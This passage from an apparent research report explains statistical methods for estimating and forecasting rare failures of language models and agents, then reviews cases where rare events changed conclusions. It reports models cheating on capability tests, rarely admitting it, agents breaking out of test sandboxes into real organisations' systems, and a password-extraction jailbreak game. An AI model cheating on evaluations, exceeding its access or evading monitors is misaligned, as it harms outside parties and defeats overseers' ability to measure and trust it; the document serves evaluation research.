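Under the unequal penalty, a method whose estimates are always 100 times too high has an average penalty of 3.6. A method whose estimates are exactly right for 99% of tokens and 1,000 times too low for the rest does worse, with an average penalty of 9.9.

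The benchmark results follow this pattern. Splitting beat recombination under the equal penalty on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model, but recombination won on all three under the unequal penalty. A company deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer recombination, because it overestimates, while a team that has to investigate every alarm might prefer splitting.

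The benchmark's "true" rates are also uncertain. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured rate has a relative error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest occurrences, splitting no longer consistently beat recombination under the equal penalty. Its remaining advantage was mostly on rare tokens.

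The two papers also rank the older methods differently. Wu and Hilton found that the search methods beat recombination, while Parulekar and Liu found the reverse. This is probably mainly because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which turned estimates of zero into small positive numbers. That adjustment is impossible in practice because the true probabilities are unknown. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the recombination code, which improved that method's results.

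In practice, repeated splitting estimates can agree closely and still be far too low, so their agreement is little evidence that they are correct. When the researchers repeated splitting five times for each of 264 targets, the five estimates usually agreed closely, even where all five were far from the truth. Differences between repetitions accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors. The fitted distribution seems to be largely responsible for these errors. On hexadecimal strings, the hardest source, 1 of 12 estimates was at least 1,000 times too low. When the researchers replaced their distribution with a normal one, which makes extreme activations much rarer, 11 of 12 were that low.

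Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long as recombination for each target.

All these tests used transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with one to four layers, and every rare event was the output of a single target token. The tokens in each input were independent of one another, unlike the words in a real prompt. We don't know whether any of the rankings hold for large models, let alone for an agent that fails over hundreds of steps.

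### Rare outputs to a fixed query

Importance sampling is easier to apply when the query is fixed and only the model's output varies. The model computes the probability of each token it writes, so evaluators with access to the model can calculate the exact probability of a whole output. They don't need to know how often users send the query.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability that a query elicits a harmful answer. The method samples from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. It weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If 20% of the copy's answers are harmful and their average weight is 0.0005, the original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is 0.2 × 0.0005, or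 1 in 10,000.

The copy has to give harmful answers more often than the original without becoming too different from it. A drastically altered copy might give many harmful answers, but in words the original would hardly ever use. Most weights would then be close to zero, and the estimate would depend on a few samples. Angell and colleagues therefore use a small part of their queries to choose, among many possible copies, the one whose outputs best match the original's harmful outputs.

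They tested the method on five open-weight models with 313 harmful requests, and on two of those models with harmless questions that might invite flattery or made-up facts. Its estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they report estimating rates of about 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. The advantage was greatest for the rarest behaviour. Because the method needs fewer samples, they could also study how rewording a query changes its risk and forecast the risk of unseen queries.

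The 500 samples give only a rough estimate, though. The plain-sampling reference used 10,000 samples per query. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that yields one harmful answer on average and none 37% of the time, so the reference has a relative error of about 100%. The main comparison also left out queries for which the reference was zero, which makes the remaining reference rates too high on average for queries with low failure rates. If the method still needed 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, an estimate with a 10% error at this rate would take about 50,000 samples.

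Some of the estimates are too low for evaluators to check with 10,000 plain samples. For one request, the method gave a rate of about 5 in a trillion for Microsoft's Phi-4 and exactly zero for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Those estimates may be right, or the altered copies may have missed the harmful answers that the original models are most likely to give.

Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. They suggest extending the method to longer conversations by simulating the user and multiplying the weights of all the replies. But small differences between the copy and the original accumulate. If the weight of each reply typically varies by 30% around its average of 1, independently of the others, then after 50 replies the products vary so much that 1,000 conversations are only about as informative as 13 equally weighted ones. For a long agent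 session, the method could easily need more samples than sampling directly from the original, even if it needs fewer for a single reply.

### Exploring rare outputs

A probability alone doesn't tell developers what the rare outputs look like. Dorman and colleagues, who studied hard-to-read text from a small story-writing model, wanted to examine the outputs as well as count them. Their method repeatedly cuts a story at a random point and lets the model rewrite the rest. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours text with a high difficulty score φ. In the long run, a story x appears in proportion to

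$$p(x)\,e^{b\,\varphi(x)}$$

where b sets how strongly the method favours difficult text. Dorman and colleagues increased b gradually, then combined and reweighted all the samples to recover the model's own distribution. With about 400 million generated tokens, roughly the same number as for the 4.2 million stories they sampled directly, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower.

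The researchers also compared their results with those from only the first half of each random walk. Some estimates for the most extreme text changed by nearly their full value, so they trust those estimates only to the right order of magnitude.

The hardest text was highly repetitive. In one story, the model wrote the syllable "ru" dozens of times in a row. No person would write this, but the model gave it a fairly high probability once the repetition had begun. Dorman and colleagues therefore suggest counting repeated tokens as a warning sign while the model is still writing, because the count takes little compute and a reliable difficulty score needs complete sentences.

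Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, this one doesn't require access to the model's internals. But like the searches in the previous section, it needs a score that rises gradually as the output approaches the behaviour of interest. If a judge only outputs "harmful" or "not harmful", evaluators would have to build a smoother score, as the researchers recommend for properties that are rarely present.

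### The limit set by the judge

The methods so far assume that h(x) is correct. This assumption is safe when the event is defined by a particular token or a readability score, which a script can determine exactly. Deciding whether an answer is harmful usually requires a judge, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can be wrong.

Let f be the share of harmless outputs that the judge wrongly flags and s the share of real failures that it catches. The rate of flagged outputs is

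$$P(\text{flag}) = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose the judge flags every real failure and also 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a million outputs contain 100 real failures and produce about 1,000 false flags. About 91% of the flags are then false, and the estimated failure rate is about 11 times too high. Sampling more outputs makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error.

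Evaluators could subtract the expected number of false flags, but only if they knew the false-positive rate f precisely. A 10% error in f would shift the estimated failure rate by as much as the true failure rate. To estimate the failure rate to within 10% this way, they would need to know f to within 1%, which would take about 10 million outputs already known to be harmless.

A better judge would also solve the problem. To keep false flags below 10% of all flags, it could wrongly flag at most 1 in 90,000 harmless outputs. By the rule of three, the evaluators would need to test it on about 270,000 harmless outputs, with no false flags, to show with 95% confidence that it was this accurate.

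A second check of the flagged outputs is usually cheaper, because it covers 1,100 outputs instead of a million. How much it helps depends on whether the second judge makes the same mistakes as the first:

| Second check of 1,100 flags | Real failures left | False flags left | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 91% |
| Independent judge that confirms 1% of false flags | 100 | 10 | 9% |
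| Similar judge that repeats half of the mistakes | 100 | 500 | 83% |

Asking the same language model again with a slightly different prompt may be closer to the last row. People are more likely to make different mistakes from the model's, but they cost more. At five minutes per output, reviewing 1,100 flags takes about 92 hours. Reviewing a random 100 of them would take about eight hours, but it would find only about nine real failures, and the estimate would have an error of over 30%.

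Review time rises quickly for rarer failures. At a rate of 1 in a million, the same judge produces 1,000 false flags for every real failure. Collecting 100 real failures by plain sampling would mean reviewing about 100,000 flags, which would take more than 8,000 hours.

The judge's errors still affect an estimate made with importance sampling, because harmless answers that are wrongly flagged are weighted too. In the example of the altered copy, where 20% of answers are harmful with an average weight of 0.0005, the harmless answers have an average weight of 1.25. In 500 samples, there is a 33% chance of at least one false flag. One false flag of average weight adds 0.0025 to the estimate, which is 25 times the true rate. Such a flag is easy to spot because its weight is about 2,500 times that of a typical harmful answer, so evaluators can review the flags with the largest weights first. They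 shouldn't discard these flags without review, because a large weight can also belong to a real failure that the copy rarely produces.

Checking the flagged outputs can't recover the failures that the judge missed. If the judge catches only 80 of the 100 failures, the other 20 are scattered among almost a million unflagged outputs, and a random check of 1,000 of those would have a 98% chance of finding none. Measuring s on outputs already known to be failures takes much less checking. With 100 such examples, perhaps from forced runs, evaluators could estimate s to within about 4 percentage points and divide the number of confirmed failures by that estimate. The estimate of s would still be too high if the judge caught a smaller share of natural failures than of forced ones, and too low if it caught a larger share.

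A script can detect some failures without a language model as the judge. If the fictitious agent's severe failures always involve unauthorised use of credentials, a script can search the log for every use of credentials. The script would probably produce far fewer false flags than a judge that reads whole transcripts and decides whether the agent behaved badly, but if that assumption were wrong, it would miss the severe failures that didn't involve credentials.

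## Can failures at deployment scale be forecast from a small test?

Suppose 1,000 jailbreak attempts against a model have all failed, and its developer wants to know whether any of the next 100,000 will succeed. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the success rate, but it doesn't account for the possibility that some attempts came much closer to success than others. In February 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed measuring how close each attempt came and extrapolating from the closest ones.

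Forecasts from a small test can work well if the riskiest queries after release are more extreme versions of the riskiest test queries, but they can be far too low if real use includes a rare kind of query that the test lacks, as is usually the case with a rare trigger.

### Extending a line

The testers first estimate each query's elicitation probability p, the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour of interest. They then convert p into a score:

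$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, which makes it easier to extrapolate than a probability. The testers sort the scores and estimate how rare each of the high ones is. Among m queries, for example, about i/m of all queries should score at least as high as the i-th highest. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, where S is the share of queries with a score above ψ:

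$$\ln S = a\psi + b$$

To forecast the riskiest of n queries, they set S to 1/n, solve for the score, and convert it back to a probability:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the tenth riskiest has a probability of 1 in 100 million. The eight queries ranked between them lie on the line joining those two points, which has slope a = −3.32 and intercept b = −14.28.

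| Rarity of the query | Score ψ | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.91 | 0.00000001 | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.53 | 0.01 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.83 | 0.1 | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −0.14 | 0.32 | forecast |

Sampling one answer to each query would have given the testers only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of seeing a failure. Yet the line predicts that the riskiest of 100,000 queries will produce a failure about one time in ten.

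The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws approximately follows one of three types of distribution. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of exceeding a high value x is roughly

$$S(x) \approx e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$$

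where μ and β are constants. The logarithm of S is then a straight line in x. The theory doesn't guarantee that the scores of a language model belong to the Gumbel type. The Anthropic researchers motivate that choice by an analogy with training, in which a model's average error falls predictably as developers spend more computation. Trying more queries and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimisation, so its results might follow a similar curve. This is a reason to try the method, but only experiments can show whether the line is straight.

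### Three measures of risk

The same line gives forecasts of three quantities. The last column continues the invented example.

| Measure | Definition | Forecast in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | the highest elicitation probability among n queries | 10% for 100,000 queries |
| Behaviour frequency | the share of queries with an elicitation probability above a chosen threshold | 1 in 100,000 for a threshold of 10%, 1 in 5.4 million for a threshold of 50% |
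| Aggregate risk | the probability of at least one failure if the model answers each of n queries once | 43% for 100,000 queries |

If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the aggregate risk is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Aggregate risk is much higher than worst-query risk here because many slightly less risky queries also contribute. A developer worried about a reusable jailbreak would look mainly at worst-query risk or behaviour frequency. Aggregate risk matters more when a single bad answer would do serious harm.

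### How accurate the forecasts were

The Anthropic researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000. They did this for two Claude models and the base models that Anthropic had trained them from. They compared the results with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

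The line's forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the actual risk 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude in tests with 100 queries to 1.3 in tests with 1,000.

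The advantage over the baseline was larger for behaviour frequency, where the line's average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude and the baseline's was 3.7. The researchers also had Claude answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown under 100,000 different system prompts. For the frequency of system prompts that led it to choose the misaligned answer, the line's average error was 1.05 orders of magnitude and the baseline's was 4.10.

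In most of the experiments on dangerous substances, p was the probability that the model would produce one specific sentence containing the harmful information. The researchers could calculate this directly from the model's token probabilities, so they could measure tiny values without sampling. But a model can give the same information in many other words, so the probability of one sentence understates the risk. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained a relevant keyword. The forecasts were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, but the largest deployment had just 10,000 queries.

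Sampling error can also inflate the forecast. If 1,000 queries all had an elicitation probability of 1% and the testers sampled 100 answers to each, the highest estimate would probably be 5 or 6%. A line through the ten highest estimates would predict even higher risks at deployment, although every query has the same risk.

All these results assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This assumption could fail if attackers change their queries in response to a model's defences, or if users find new uses for a more capable model. The simulated deployments were also at most three orders of magnitude larger than the tests. The Anthropic researchers expect the method to work for billions of queries because the line needs extending only a little further on a logarithmic scale. They are right if the line stays straight, but checking that would require a test about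 as large as the deployment.

### Unseen wordings of familiar requests

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, rather than of one fixed sentence. They had a language model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, with much the same meaning and no jailbreak tricks, and found that wording could change the risk by many orders of magnitude. For the request mentioned earlier, the riskiest rewordings raised the estimated risk from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 on Phi-4, and from zero to 14% on Qwen2.5-7B. A test with one wording per request can therefore miss most of the risk.

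They then divided the 7,725 rewordings at random into a test set (30%) and a deployment set (70%). Let F(τ) be the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ. The probability that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

If 1 in 1,000 test queries exceeds 10%, for example, a deployment of 500 queries has a 39% chance of containing at least one that does. Forecasts from the test set closely matched the deployment set at several thresholds.

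This forecast is easier than the one a developer usually needs. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. Each request had 25 rewordings, and the chance that all 25 landed in the deployment set was about 0.01%, so almost every request in deployment also appeared in the test in different words. The experiment shows that developers can forecast the risk of new wordings, but it provides little evidence about new kinds of request.

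### Where the errors come from

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse why the straight-line forecasts go wrong. For the highest score in a deployment, they split the error into three terms, plus a remainder that is small for many distributions:

$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual score} = T + C - G + \text{remainder}$$

T is noise, because the ten highest scores in a test depend on which queries the testers happened to draw. It is present even if the true line is straight, and on average it usually makes the forecast too high. With ten scores and a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast would be right for a deployment 4.6 times larger than the real one. This may partly explain why the Anthropic researchers' forecasts were too high more often than too low.

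C is the error due to curvature. The forecast is too high if the scores rise more slowly than a straight line as queries get rarer, and too low if they rise faster. Fitting the line to more than ten scores usually reduces the noise but can increase this error, because a longer stretch of a curve is harder to approximate with a straight line.

G is the gap that results when deployment contains a rare, riskier kind of query and the test doesn't. It can only make the forecast too low. If the rare kind makes up a share ε of all queries, the probability that a test of m queries misses it and a deployment of N queries includes it is

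$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\right]$$

For the fictitious agent, with ε = 1/8,000, a test of 1,000 runs and a deployment of a million, this probability is 88%.

Schwarzer and Niekum built a password game with a rare trigger that is likely to appear in deployment but not in a small test. A model's instructions contain a secret password that it must never reveal, and each user prompt tries to extract it. Most prompts use moderately effective jailbreak templates, but 0.32% end in a string that an algorithm has optimised to make the model leak the password. If the prompts are independent draws, there is an 82% chance that a test of 44 prompts contains none of these strings and a deployment of 891 contains at least one.

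The forecast also failed on real prompts, not just in the game designed to make it fail. The prompts were marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the score came from the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although the deployment was only about eight times the size of the test.

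The result casts doubt on the earlier finding that forecasts are too low only about a third of the time, although an offensive first word is a mild failure and all the prompts came from one dataset. The Anthropic researchers generated all the queries for a substance from one set of instructions, so the queries probably resembled one another more than real users' prompts do. Real prompts cover many topics and styles, so a small test is more likely to miss a risky kind of prompt.

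### Why a better forecaster can't solve this

Srivastava's lower bound on the error of black-box tests, described earlier, also applies to forecasts. Two agents that differ only when all three circumstances occur together get the same scores in a test without such runs, so any forecast based on those scores is wrong for at least one of them. A more complicated curve, another statistical distribution or a neural network trained to forecast would have the same problem.

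A forecast requires the observed scores to be related to the scores it predicts. If an agent's risk rose with each additional circumstance, a test of 1,000 runs would contain about seven runs with two circumstances, and their higher scores would tilt the line upwards. This could at least warn the evaluators that worse combinations exist. But one or two circumstances make no difference to the fictitious agent, so its ordinary scores are unrelated to its behaviour under the trigger.

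A large enough test solves the problem but may also make the forecast unnecessary. The ten highest scores would all come from triggered runs only if the test contained at least ten such runs, which takes about 80,000 runs on average. Those ten runs would include about eight severe failures, so the evaluators would already know about the danger. With only one or two triggered runs, the line would depend heavily on their exact number.

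### Training the model to fail predictably

A forecaster can't recover information that the test lacks, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model rather than the forecaster. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, measure the error, and adjust the model to reduce it. Over many steps, this should make the risk of rare inputs consistent with the risk of common ones.

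The model could become easier to forecast by becoming riskier, as happened in a trial without safeguards. The squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore ignores any adjustment that would directly raise an input's risk score. It also penalises changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

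This version was tested in the password game, with a 0.6-billion-parameter language model, and in simulated grids where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping on traps. About 0.15% of the grids had traps. The table shows how many times smaller the squared forecast error became on passwords and grids not used in training. Calibration means correcting the forecasts with a linear formula fitted to the training data.

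| Method | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration only | under 6 | 6 |
| Training to reduce risk directly | under 6 | 15 |
| Training to reduce risk, plus calibration | under 6 | 26 |
| Training for accurate forecasts | about 60 | 14 |
| Training for accurate forecasts, plus calibration | about 75 | 52 |

A squared error 60 times smaller means a typical error about eight times smaller. In the grid, training for accurate forecasts did better than ordinary risk reduction only after calibration.

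In the password game, both kinds of training also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, so a developer has little practical need for an accurate forecast of the remaining risk. The forecast training did less damage to the model, though. Models trained this way answered 14 to 16 of 16 ordinary prompts normally, compared with 0 to 9 for models trained only to reduce risk.

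Much of the improvement may also come from narrowing the spread of the scores, which reduces the forecast error even if the scores still don't follow a line. In a harder version of the password game, the main method reduced the squared error by a factor of 185. When Schwarzer and Niekum adjusted for the narrower spread, the factor fell to 0.2, meaning the forecast was worse than before training. They regard this adjustment as a diagnostic, since other adjustments would give other numbers, and they note that a narrower spread does make forecasts more accurate.

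They therefore offer a second version that limits how far the scores can move. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, and little of this gain came from squeezing the scores. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of WildChat prompts. These gains are more modest, but they are better evidence that training can make a model's rare failures more predictable. Their first attempts to use the main version on the WildChat prompts ruined the models' replies because they applied the penalty for changing ordinary behaviour at the wrong point in the output.

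The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, and all the language model scores came from a single output token. Schwarzer and Niekum found no trend with model size, but nobody knows whether the training would work on a frontier model or on an agent that acts over hundreds of steps.

Training against a risk score can also make it a worse measure of risk. In the password game, the score depends only on the first token of the reply, so a model could learn to start with something harmless and leak the password later. To check, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of several 4-billion-parameter models. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them after the first token, while the trained models never leaked it.

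This is reassuring about one way of gaming the score. But even if the replies were independent, the rule of three would only put the leak rate below about 1 in 2,700, a much weaker claim than a reduction of 40 orders of magnitude. An agent can also do harm in many ways that a particular score doesn't measure. If the fictitious agent learned in training to avoid the commands that a monitor checks but kept using the credentials by another route, the forecast could become very accurate without the agent becoming any safer. Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking trained models with measurements that weren't used in training.

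The training data must also include examples of the rare inputs. The passwords in the final test were new, but the model had trained on the same kinds of attack. Developers wouldn't have to know the fictitious agent's trigger in advance, but they would need training sets large enough to contain it. A set of 80,000 runs would include only about ten triggered ones. The method is therefore most useful to a developer who can run a few very large tests at the start and then needs many forecasts from small ones.

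## How have omitted rare events changed conclusions?

A test that misses the fictitious agent's trigger underestimates the expected cost by a factor of about eleven. Real evaluations rarely allow such an exact comparison, because nobody knows the true failure rate. But in several published cases, an earlier conclusion no longer held after evaluators or developers sampled more answers, reread old transcripts or tested under a new condition. Not all of these failures were rare. Some were common under a condition that the usual tests left out, and some had been in the logs for months.

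### Which model is safer

Angell and colleagues gave five models their 313 harmful requests without any jailbreaks. They first took one answer to each request using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Then they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at a temperature of 1. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer. The last column, calculated from their results, shows the share of harmless answers the judge would have to flag by mistake to produce the 10,000-answer figure if no answers were actually harmful.

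| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers | Judge error that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 1 in 1,900 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 1 in 7,400 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 1 in 9,800 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 1 in 32,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 1 in 51,000 |

Llama-3.1-8B failed on 5 requests when it answered each one once, and failed at least once on about 230 when it answered each one 10,000 times. An evaluator who had seen only the single answers might have concluded that the model reliably refuses 98% of such requests. That conclusion is wrong if the judge graded the answers correctly.

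The 74% is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer, not the share of answers that were harmful, so it can only rise as the number of answers grows. About 230 harmful answers among the 3.13 million, or 1 in 13,600, would be enough to produce it. The two columns also differ in temperature, so repetition may not account for the whole increase.

The ranking changed for one pair of models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which tie in the first column. When Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers to each of 100 requests, Llama failed on 11 requests and Qwen on 17. They report that the order reverses after 1,000 answers, and by 10,000 Llama is ten points worse. Qwen probably fails fairly often on a small set of requests, while Llama probably fails rarely on a larger set. Which model is safer depends on whether the developer worries about people who ask once or about someone who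 keeps asking.

The other models kept their order, but the gaps between them changed a lot. With one answer per request, Phi-4 failed on 3 requests and Llama-3.1-8B on 5, a difference that could easily be chance. With 10,000 answers per request, they failed on about 85 and 230.

Judge error is a serious concern here because the judge is a small fine-tuned language model, and an error rate of 1 in 7,400 would be very good for such a judge. However, the same judge flagged at least one answer on only 17.9% of Olmo-3-7B's requests. If it makes mistakes equally often on both models, false flags can explain at most 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points, and at least 56 are real.

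That assumption may be wrong, because a flat refusal is easier to score than a partial answer. In one example, a Llama answer warned that fake documents are illegal and then gave general steps for making them, and the judge scored it as harmful. Whether this is a failure depends on how useful the steps were. Most of the increase is probably real, but determining how much would require reading a sample of the flagged answers.

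Rewording requests had a large effect even with few answers. For each of 100 requests, the researchers took the rewording with the highest estimated risk and drew 100 answers to it. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% on Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% on Qwen2.5-7B. These increases don't depend on the accuracy of the importance-sampling estimates, because the researchers sampled the answers directly from the model.

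Some rewordings are milder than the originals. For example, a request for how to beat up a neighbour without getting caught became a request for how to confront him physically and avoid detection. Angell and colleagues found the rewordings generally equivalent in meaning, but where a rewording softens the request, part of the increase may come from the model answering a less harmful question.

### How capable a model is

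In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result depended on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated, by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a disallowed strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
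| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. In METR's earlier study of its modelling assumptions, the choice of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty and often changed the horizon by a factor of 2. The 270-hour figure is about nine times the length of the longest task in the suite, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

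METR didn't publish how often the model cheated, only that the detected rate was higher than for any public model it had tested with the same harness. We can estimate a rough minimum because discarding the cheating runs left several long tasks without any data, so the model must have cheated in every run of those tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation normally includes six runs per task and about 1,000 runs in all. If "several" means at least three tasks and METR followed its usual procedure, the model cheated in at least 18 runs, or nearly 2% of the total, though the true rate could be many times higher.

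Cheating was therefore common compared with the fictitious agent's trigger, which occurs in 1 of 8,000 runs. Cheating changed the result so much because it affected long tasks, which largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. The change came from a decision about how to classify these runs and had little to do with rarity. A sensitivity analysis can vary that decision without new data, as METR did here.

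The effect of that decision depends on the model. If a model never cheated, all three treatments would give the same horizon, and an analyst might conclude that the choice doesn't matter. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes similar behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs, but the rate showed no clear trend with capability, so an evaluator can't assume that the next model will cheat about as often as the last.

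Even METR's strict figure counts any undetected cheating as success. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. UK AISI treats its own rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. Asking the models doesn't solve the problem, since they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't discuss it at all. METR says it might worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, since the model might have learned to avoid detection.

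METR had no usable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still judged that the model was not far beyond existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. A developer whose release decision depended only on the time horizon would have had no result to use.

### Whether agents stay inside the test

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. According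 to Willison (2026), six runs were involved, four of them affecting the same organisation, and the earliest incident was in April.

Six in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. If Anthropic had checked 1,000 transcripts at random, it would have had a 96% chance of missing all six. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, it would have had to read about 55,000.

This figure uses Anthropic's total, which covers every run in which internet access was possible. In many of those runs, the agent may never have found a way to the internet. The probability that Claude breaks into a real system when it has a working connection could therefore be much higher.

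The evidence had also been available since the spring. The agents were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve finding a hidden piece of text. If a script checks only whether the agent found the text, a break-in at an outside company doesn't affect the score. More runs would not have revealed these incidents unless someone also changed what the evaluation measured.

In the last week of July, agents in a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. UK AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. The attempts failed and UK AISI knows of no real harm, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes.

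If ten runs were independent and had the same 10-in-122 chance of such an action, the probability that all ten would be clean is

$$\left(1-\frac{10}{122}\right)^{10} \approx 0.425$$

A small pilot could thus easily have missed the problem, but the chance of that depended on which models it tested. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the evaluation covered seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, so at least eight of the ten affected runs used Mythos 5. If UK AISI had divided the runs evenly, each model would have had about 17, and the chance of ten Mythos 5 runs all being clean would have been less than 1%. Ten runs of any of the five models with no recorded actions would probably have shown nothing. Even 17 clean runs would be weak evidence about each of those five, since the upper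 limit on its rate would still be about 16%.

The conditions in the two sets of incidents were similar but not identical:

| | Anthropic's incidents | UK AISI's incident |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | open by mistake | open on purpose, so that agents could download tools |
| Instructions | the agents had no internet access | which networks were in scope, but no explicit rules for using the internet |
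| Cyber safeguards | off | off |
| Affected runs | 6 of 141,006 | 10 of 122 |

*Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) describes the instructions to Anthropic's agents, which were false, so an agent that followed them had some reason to treat a real company's system as part of the exercise. OpenAI describes the instructions in UK AISI's runs, and UK AISI identifies the lack of explicit rules as a possible contributing cause of its own incident. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that the safeguards were off in both cases because the evaluators wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

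The behavior clearly required a working internet connection, so finding no problems in a fully sealed sandbox is little evidence of what an agent would do with internet access. Unlike the fictitious agent's trigger, internet access is common in real use, but evaluators had deliberately removed it from ordinary tests.

The roles of the other circumstances are less certain. The share of runs affected was almost 2,000 times as high at UK AISI as at Anthropic, but the models, tasks and ways of counting runs all differed, so the comparison can't identify a cause. Evaluators could recreate the failing combination in a simulated internet, then restore the safeguards or clarify the rules, making one change at a time.

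UK AISI found another possible trigger by accident. In an earlier cybersecurity test, a configuration error had made the task impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but caused no damage. We can't tell from a single case how often impossible tasks lead to this behaviour, but evaluators could easily include such tasks on purpose.

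### Whether a service is working normally

An intermittent fault can also make a service worse while its evaluations look normal. In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem of three overlapping infrastructure bugs that had degraded some of Claude's answers during August and early September. One bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

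The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next requests were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had a run of poor answers while most noticed nothing. Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It acknowledged that its evaluations had not captured the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

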